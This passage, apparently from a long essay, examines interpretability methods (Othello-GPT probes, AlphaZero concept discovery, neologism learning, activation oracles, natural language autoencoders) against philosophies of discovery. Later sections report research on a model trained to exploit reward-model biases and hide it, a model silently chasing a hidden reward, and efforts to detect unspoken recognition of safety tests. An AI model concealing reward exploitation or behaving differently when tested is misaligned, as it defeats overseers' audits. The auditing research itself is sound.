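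A nonlinear probe can solve the problem by adding *s* and *t* and ignoring the sign of the result. This gives 2 for both black rows and 0 for both white rows. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had learned something similar.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically, with these results at the best layer:

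| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The 75% is about what a probe would score if it could recognise empty squares but not the colours of discs. On average over a game, roughly half the squares are empty, so the probe would get those right and guess the colours of about half the discs correctly. A probe of an untrained network can score nearly as well, because the network's activations still carry some information about which squares the players have used.

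Intervening also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the activations, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Attention heads provide evidence for the new labels that doesn't depend on probes. Some attend only to every second move, so they pick out one player's moves. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained other models on several variants of the game, some on more than one variant at once, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate for each.

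### What the objection got right

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the linear result resolved the worry that the probe, rather than the network, had computed the board. This is largely true for the position as a whole, but the worry was probably justified for colour. If Nanda's guess is right, the network supplied whose turn it was and whether each disc belonged to that player, and the nonlinear probe worked out the colour from these.

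The untrained network could not have revealed this. The probe failed there because the network did not provide the owner of each disc in a form the probe could use. The probe's success on the trained network shows only that something useful was present.

The intervention also could not have revealed whether the network represents discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues altered the activations at a point in the game when it was a particular player's turn. If Black is about to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". Researchers can tell the two descriptions apart only by comparing positions with different players to move. An intervention can therefore confirm that a network uses a feature without showing that the researcher has described it correctly. Schindler's requirement that an account distinguish a thing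 from its known rivals is useful here, but Li and colleagues had not considered the rival description in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to probe for. They also doubt that whether a representation is linear always depends on the network alone. Suppose a neuron's activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but one looking for squared distance, because it appears in the formula for gravity, would call it linear.

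The form of a probe can also hide structure. Linear probes for Othello produce 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and nothing in the method links "F5 is mine" to "F6 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026) trained a probe that learns one list of numbers for each square and another for each label, then combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many learned numbers as the linear probes, and they could calculate the 192 directions from it almost exactly. The linear probes had therefore found correct directions, but could not express the structure that connects them.

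### A model of the board or rules of thumb

The probes show that Othello-GPT's activations contain the board position, but not how the network computes it or how much its predictions depend on it. A person would normally update the board after each move. A transformer with eight layers can't perform 60 such updates one after another, so it must compute the position in fewer sequential steps.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that other researchers had found in an early layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning that they belong to the player who has just moved. This is right when the move has flipped the discs on those squares. If it hasn't, B4 or C4 may still belong to the player whose turn it is, and other parts of the network then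 have to correct the mistake.

Singh and colleagues looked for more rule-following neurons using decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from the answers to up to four successive questions, such as whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each of 913 neurons, out of 2,048. The researchers then switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one pattern that makes a move legal. On squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern was present. When a different pattern made the same move legal, a drop that large occurred in 0.76% of cases. The neurons evidently do what their rules describe, but switching them off usually didn't reduce the move's probability that much, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

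Many of these rules use a model of the board, so they are not evidence against one. The early layers seem to estimate who owns each disc, partly by fallible rules, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 then apply further rules to the result. A network can represent the position accurately even if it uses a large collection of shortcuts to compute it.

Nanda and colleagues found, however, that the board representation does not fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicts legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board. This happens more often as the board fills up, perhaps because nearly every empty square is then a legal move. But changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, which suggests that the network uses the board representation as well as some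 other method. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) similarly treats Othello-GPT as having a world model (an internal representation of the situation its data describe) but also relying on brittle rules of thumb.

How well the network tracks the board also depends on the games it is trained on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that when a network is trained on random games, the total probability it gives to illegal moves peaks at about 7%, near the end of the game. They contrast this with earlier work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues on a network trained on championship games. That network could predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa's team replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. This fits the weaker probe results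 for championship games, where players choose good moves and the network can learn typical sequences instead of the rules.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that did not depend on probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's. After this mapping, the activations were very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for a board model than probes provide. Their method avoids the problem of choosing labels, but the models had all learned from the same lists of moves, so their activations could be similar in many ways without representing a board.

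The most serious challenge comes from chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves. The models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. The researchers then had a program play against the models, always choosing the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The program drew an illegal move in 97% of games against a standard model trained on 10 million random games.

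Balogh and Jelasity also used linear probes to read the board. If a model chose an illegal move because it had lost track of the position, the move should often have been legal on the board read by the probe. In the models trained on the largest datasets, this was true of fewer than one in five of the illegal moves provoked by a program designed to make the probe misread the board. The probe usually had enough of the board right to show that the move was illegal. They conclude that in most of their models, the board read by the probe has no causal role in choosing a move.

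That conclusion may be too strong. The probes read the last layer, where a model has nearly finished choosing its move. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probes made more errors at the last layer than at the one before, and the neurons that use the board come even earlier. Unlike the Othello researchers, Balogh and Jelasity did not alter the board representation in earlier layers. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a network uses information just because a probe can read it accurately.

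### Which came first

Li and colleagues had the idea of a board before they looked for one. Earlier work on chess had suggested that networks trained on moves keep track of the position, and they had to give each probe a list of possible answers before training it. This makes the board a what-that discovery. But their concept was slightly wrong, and Nanda corrected it by examining a neuron whose function he did not know.

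This mistake was smaller than the one that led to the Leyden jar. The discs really do have colours, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours". Li and colleagues had found the board position they were looking for, but were wrong to think that the network represents the discs by colour rather than as "mine" or "yours".

Kuhn's account explains why Nanda noticed the problem. He expected linear representations, so the failure of the linear probes was an anomaly to him, whereas Li and colleagues had accepted it as a finding about the network. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had made the same prediction before the result was known, in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of the original researchers. Olah thought the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from something linear, while Wattenberg thought the representation itself was nonlinear. Wattenberg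 later co-wrote the paper that showed Olah was right.

The colour labels had a similar effect to the fixed dose of nitric oxide that chemists used to test air. Each was part of a standard procedure that relied on an unstated assumption, and changing the procedure revealed what it had hidden. But the nitric oxide test led Priestley to mistake a new gas for a familiar one, whereas the colour labels led researchers to mistake a familiar kind of representation for an unusual one.

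A failed probe is also harder to interpret than a strange residue in a chemist's jar. The network may not represent the concept, the probe may be too simple, or the labels may be wrong, and the error rate alone does not show which. And a probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought to label. Nanda and colleagues later found that Othello-GPT also represents which discs the latest move has flipped. They had not expected this, but they had to choose the labels "flipped" and "not flipped" before they could detect it.

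Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves in Othello-GPT without training on labels. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next, and looked for steps that were unusually short compared with those in legal games. The method scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, or 75% when it used the latents of the best sparse autoencoder they tried. Probes trained on labelled examples were much more accurate, and could also identify which rule a move had broken. The unlabelled method could detect only that something was unusual, and the researchers needed the rules of Othello to know that the unusual moves were often illegal.

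## AlphaZero's chess concepts that had no human name

Probes can't help find concepts that people don't have, and DeepMind's AlphaZero may contain some. It learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched it for concepts that chess players already used, and found many. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) searched for concepts that players lacked, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them.

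### Directions from lines of play

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search program that explores how the game might continue. In any position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that the selected line contains more of some concept than a rejected line does, and that the network represents this concept as a direction. They therefore looked for a direction that was stronger in the selected line than in the rejected one after every move. When a plan seemed to work by preventing something, they looked for a direction that was weaker in the selected line.

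As an invented example, suppose a layer has three neurons and the strength must be at least 1 greater on the preferred line. The activations after two moves are:

| Line | After move 1 | After move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (4, 1, 2) | (5, 1, 3) |
| Rejected | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 3) |

The direction (0.5, 0, 0) has strengths of 2 and 2.5 on the preferred line and 1 and 1 on the rejected one, so it passes. The direction (0, −1, −1) also passes, with strengths of −3 and −4 on the preferred line and −4 and −5 on the rejected one. The method chooses the direction whose numbers have the smallest total, ignoring minus signs, which favours directions that use few neurons. Here it chooses (0.5, 0, 0).

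Two comparisons are weak evidence that (0.5, 0, 0) represents anything a player would call an idea. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons, and in a space that large, many directions will fit one position and no other. They narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves, and then applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than a fifth of the positions that fitted the direction. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions. When they instead trained the early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, it learned the concept more slowly. But training on the concept's positions also improved its play in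 random positions, so it was learning something general too.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, extracted the main directions in each set of activations, and tried to rebuild each candidate from them. They kept a candidate only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than those from grandmasters' games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than two directions in a hundred survived both filters. The test measures what happens in human games, which is not quite the same as what humans know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

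The researchers could run both filters without knowing what any direction meant, and they found the directions that passed hard to describe. In a position that fits one of them, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black attacks it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had stayed on its original square. In another position that fits the same direction, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king.

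Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also mapped how the direction relates to concepts that already have names and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, though these links don't define the concept.

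### What the four grandmasters learned

All four players had held a world championship title. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles that fitted the same directions. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random and never showed the players a label. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

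| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the gain was 9 by its own counts. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

Each player studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, the results they describe vary enough to make it at least 0.32, which puts the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero rather than seven. As a cruder check, if gains and losses were equally likely, at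 least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is modest.

It is less clear what the players learned. They may have learned 13 concepts, or only that strange-looking moves tend to be right in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test could have settled the question. The researchers made this comparison with the early version of AlphaZero but not with people. The network showed a general improvement, which is a reason to suspect that people would too. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

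There is also evidence from Go that people can learn from a superhuman program. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research that found human Go players had improved by adopting unconventional moves like those of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. This research covers many more players, but it cannot show that they learned any particular concept.

### Using a concept without stating it

The player who studied the concept with the bishop and the pawn solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural". If the gain was real and came from the concept, but the player still could not say what the puzzles had in common, it is unclear whether the player would have discovered what the concept is, in Kuhn's sense.

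Kuhn's account gives some support for saying yes. He thought scientists learn much of a paradigm by working through model solutions, without learning explicit rules. Four puzzles with AlphaZero's answers are model solutions. A player who now expects the bishop to go to g5 has also begun to expect what was once an anomaly, as Kuhn requires.

Hudson requires a discoverer to understand a thing well enough to recognise it "in a fairly reliable manner", as *Scientific Discovery* quotes him. Finding the right move in two puzzles out of four is not reliable, but a player who found it nearly every time would come close to meeting his standard, and "the idea in those four puzzles" might do as a base description, much as the giant nickel does for Sudbury. According to Duerr and Holmes Mills, Hudson also calls discovery a "reflective event", which strikes the discoverer as significant and informative.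 A player who improved without noticing anything new would fail this condition. The grandmasters did notice, since they described some of the moves as "something new".

Schindler's standard also requires the player to tell the concept apart from its known rivals. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and so is giving up material for a long-term advantage. A player might always find the right move but think of every case as provoking a weakness. Hudson could accept this, since he allows a base description to be partly false. In one of his examples, "the man with the martini" picks out the right guest at a party even though the man's glass contains ginger ale. Schindler could not, because the player has mistaken the new concept for an old one, as Priestley did with his gas.

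Neither standard clearly requires the player to put the concept into words. A player could show the discrimination Schindler asks for by sorting positions into those that call for the new idea and those that call only for a familiar one. The study did not include such a test, which would have shown whether the players saw the four puzzles as examples of one concept. Finding the right move in each puzzle does not show this.

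### The argument for new words

Schut and colleagues note that any description of a concept in ordinary language will make it resemble concepts people already have, and that a truly new one may need a new term. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, turned this thought into a general argument. Kim had also worked on the chess study. The argument has four premises:

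1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts that the other lacks, and even those they seem to share differ in detail.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine is therefore a problem of communication, in which each side must be able to refer to the other's concepts.
3. Existing words do this badly. A familiar word brings its old meaning with it, while a long description is too clumsy to use again and again.
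4. A new word can be short and precise, it can combine with other words in ordinary sentences, and it reminds people that the concept may not be one they know.

They conclude that researchers should coin new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines.

They support the first premise with the chess study and AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert commentators. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer some further support in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. In a network that plays at grandmaster level, they could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". But the deeper layers might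 still hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, as Othello-GPT did with the colours of the discs.

The third premise is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Hewitt and colleagues grant that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, but reply that people could not get far if they had to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". This shows that new words are very useful, but not that people need them to understand AI.

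The warning in the fourth premise is more convincing. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron, later called the "sentiment neuron", whose activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write its concept as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

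They also say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. A new word only helps people refer to it. For understanding, they borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn, with help, things just beyond what they can manage alone. This was one reason for testing the chess concepts on grandmasters, since the concepts would have been too far beyond a beginner.

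In a small trial, the researchers trained a new word to stand for what Google's language model Gemma treats as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2, and Gemma sometimes refused to answer. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The researchers could learn a little about what the word meant by using it, before they had a definition.

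### Asking a model to define the word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a model new words and then asked it what they meant. For each word, they added a token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, and trained only the list of numbers that represents that token. Each training example ended with a request that used the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted, followed by an answer with a chosen property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. They trained seven words this way, with 2,100 examples each.

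None of the training examples explained the new word, but the model could often describe it. For instance, it said the word for wrong answers produced responses with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the request with the model's description and measured how far the model's answers changed. In the averages below, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training examples.

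| Wording of the request | Average change |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description | 83% |
| The first synonym the model gave | 25% |
| The best synonym it gave | 39% |

This check is stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, and it tests effects, which model-written labels for latents often miss. But a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, so it could have picked up the property from how Gemma wrote. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with a word that made Gemma use "like" more often. That word's description achieved only 32% of the intended change, although the word itself achieved 103%.

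Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word also seem to describe the word's starting point rather than what it had come to mean. Training has to start from some list of numbers, and for this word it started from the list for "single". The synonyms Gemma later gave were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none of them produced more than 5% of the change.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that made it answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never seen the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works for the model but seems unrelated to the original word to people. A person might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out, so the synonym is less alien than it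 first appears, but few people would have thought of it.

The researchers had chosen all seven properties beforehand and already had words for them, so they could check the model's definitions against known answers. But like Li and colleagues looking for a board, they knew what they were looking for, and their results provide little evidence about concepts that nobody can name. A later experiment came closer to testing such concepts. The researchers trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with no ordinary name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time when given a few examples instead. This experiment tested whether the word controlled the model's output, but not whether the model could define the word.

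Gemma also could not write the new words, only read them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word that a model can also write, and uses questions about the concept as well as requests for it. This is closer to how people learn a word, but researchers must know the concept well enough to write the questions.

### Whether a new word hides ignorance

A word can make people feel that they understand something when they have only labelled it. Suppose chess players started calling AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre a "flint". They could discuss flints and look for them in old games without anyone knowing whether the original puzzles had anything in common. Having one word would also encourage them to assume that it named one thing. "Polysemantic" had this effect on researchers, if Cammarata is right about the cat-and-car neuron.

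The usual reply is that scientists often name things before they understand them, and that this helps them. Physicists spoke of cathode rays long before they agreed on what they were. Mason and Raff called the bands on the sea floor a "magnetic lineation" when their origin was unknown. Röntgen chose the letter X because he did not know what his rays were. Each name let people collect observations of the same thing and argue about its nature. Priestley's name for oxygen, "dephlogisticated air", was less helpful because it was based on a false theory. This supports Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's advice to avoid familiar words. In this respect, a latent's number is a better name than a confident description of what it represents.

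The reply works only if something other than the name determines what the name refers to. Anyone with a discharge tube could produce cathode rays and check a claim about them. For a concept in AlphaZero, the direction determines the reference, because researchers can measure whether a new position fits it. But AlphaZero's code is proprietary, so Schut and colleagues could release the puzzles they used but not the program. Other researchers can give those puzzles to more players and add the control group the original study lacked, but they cannot test whether a new position is a flint.

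## Tools that turn activations directly into text

The researchers who studied AlphaZero found directions first and then struggled to put them into words. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them. Researchers using these models don't have to isolate a neuron, direction or latent first.

### Asking questions about activations

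Language models work on lists of numbers, so researchers can insert a list taken from elsewhere. Early methods such as Patchscopes inserted a model's activations into a copy of the same model and prompted the copy to describe their meaning. The copy had never received such input during training, and its descriptions were often poor.

LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the copy for the task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes an instruction that gives the target model some attribute, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The instruction might be to act like a pirate, and a question might be about the assistant's tone. The researchers record the target's activations and train the copy to answer the questions from them. They know the right answers because they chose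 the instruction.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples from a wider range of tasks. They combined the LatentQA data with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the model predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

Their question to the model contains a placeholder for each recorded activation. After the second layer, they scale the recorded activation to the length of the placeholder's own activation and add the two. For example, if the placeholder's activation were (3, 4), with length 5, and the recorded one were (0, 20), they would shrink the recorded one to (0, 5) and add it to get (3, 9).

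In one test, the target models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, though it had not been trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way. On two of the three kinds of secret Karvonen and colleagues tested, it also did at least as well as the best method that used only the target model's text. But it often guessed, because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

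### Rebuilding the activations from the text

LatentQA needs questions with known answers, which limits it to things researchers have thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a model without them. Their tool has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. A verbaliser turns an activation (here the whole list of numbers at one token) into a few short passages of English, and a reconstructor turns the English back into an activation. Training has two stages:

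1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many pieces of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and training rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation. The reconstructor also learns from these descriptions.

The researchers score the reconstruction by comparing its average squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gave 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1. The tools for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage.

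This score does not reward a description for being true or readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the score rose. The summaries prevent this by giving the verbaliser a readable style to start from, and a penalty keeps it from straying far.

### From an activation to a rabbit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and passed it to the verbaliser. The verbaliser described the text several times as probably a joke or rhyme about a rabbit. It also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, including one about a white jacket.

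To test whether the model was planning the rhyme, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original's result from the edited version's. If the original gave (0.6, 0.2) and the edited version (0.3, 0.6), the difference would be (−0.3, 0.4). They then added a scaled version of this difference to the model's activation at the line break.

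With a large enough push, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so steering might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction said even numbers earned a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did when they steered with a random direction. But the model's behaviour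 depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up reliably on the public version.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A description can be correct without revealing anything about how the target model works. The verbaliser may have recovered the input text from the activations and answered from that, as anyone reading the text could. It may also have answered from its own knowledge, since it is a language model too. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, before Karvonen and colleagues published their oracles.

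Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate such tools, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama trained with LatentQA answered 64% correctly from activations. Ordinary Llama, given only the text and the question, also got 64%. With Ministral, accuracy was 68% from the text alone and 61% from activations. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most of the questions, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the LatentQA tool's.

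To separate the two models' knowledge, they trained target models on facts about people who did not exist. In one set, the facts fitted what a model might guess from a person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third they made up the names and the facts entirely. They then gave the target a person's name and used its activations to ask about that person. These are the results for country of origin:

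| Facts in the target model | Ordinary model, given only text | LatentQA tool, given activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Entirely invented | 0% | 0% |

The tool did well only when it could guess the answer. On the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled versions the target model had learned. Its lead in the first row may come partly from its training to answer briefly, since the researchers counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

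Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. When they asked the describing model about the target's activations, it still gave the invented favourite food 45% of the time, although the target could not have supplied that answer.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the test, using 100 invented people. Their oracles for open models named the correct fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The oracles had not learned these facts, so their training evidently helped them read something from the activations. This answers the strongest form of the objection, that such tools can never read anything from activations. But most of the answers were still wrong, so the result does not make any particular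 answer trustworthy.

The same difficulty arises in Anthropic's most impressive test of natural language autoencoders. Its researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Software agents that used a natural language autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. Some of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study.

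But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the study. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy learned the same things, but it does matter if the auditor wants to know what the model was representing when it gave a particular answer. A useful control would be to give activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbaliser and see whether it still mentioned Oxford.

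In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the problem with better training data. They argue that activations often do not contain the answers to LatentQA's questions, which encourages a model to guess. They split the target's written reasoning in two and had a language model write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but answerable from its activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change raised the score from 0.24 to 0.31, and all their changes together raised it to 0.44.

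They also filtered out guesses by asking the oracle for the secret word ten times and accepting an answer only if it came up at least eight times. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. The filter works against random guesses but would not catch a wrong answer that the oracle gives consistently because of its priors.

### What a good reconstruction shows

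Checking a description by rebuilding the activation from it seems to avoid guesses about what the model knows, but the rebuilding can succeed even when the description is wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) reported this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They examined four tools that Anthropic had released for open models and split the descriptions into separate claims. More than 75% of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a reader who saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

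One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they indicate to the reconstructor that the text is about somebody's real name, and two of the surnames resemble the correct one.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too unreliable for checking individual claims. In practice, they trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur at several tokens.

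"Unsupported" here means unsupported by the text, which is not always a fault. The first line of the couplet did not support the claim that the model was planning to write "rabbit," but that claim was the most interesting part of the description. However, planning a rhyme cannot explain the three wrong names given for a performer.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The statement "the second number is zero" rules out two of the four, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no closer on average than before. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the statement helps by ruling out (0, 1). In their tests, Flow-NLA kept much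 of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests one claim at a time by reversing it and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The reconstructor may still depend on the wording of a false claim.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) conclude in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description need not include what the activation does. Such a description could serve as a base description in Hudson's sense, since even "Tracy Ellzell" may be enough to find the right activation. It would not meet Schindler's stricter standard.

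The dispute matters most when the tools seem to reveal what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a safety test without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, but more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate generally fell when they made the evaluations more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and fell when they steered it away.

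Šekrst and Geld accept that the tool detected some difference between tests and ordinary use. They object that a state representing artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same ways. The intervention on Othello-GPT had a similar weakness, since it worked equally well whether the network represented discs as black or as "mine". Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding Claude's "thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat the tool's descriptions as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

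### Anthropic's change of priorities

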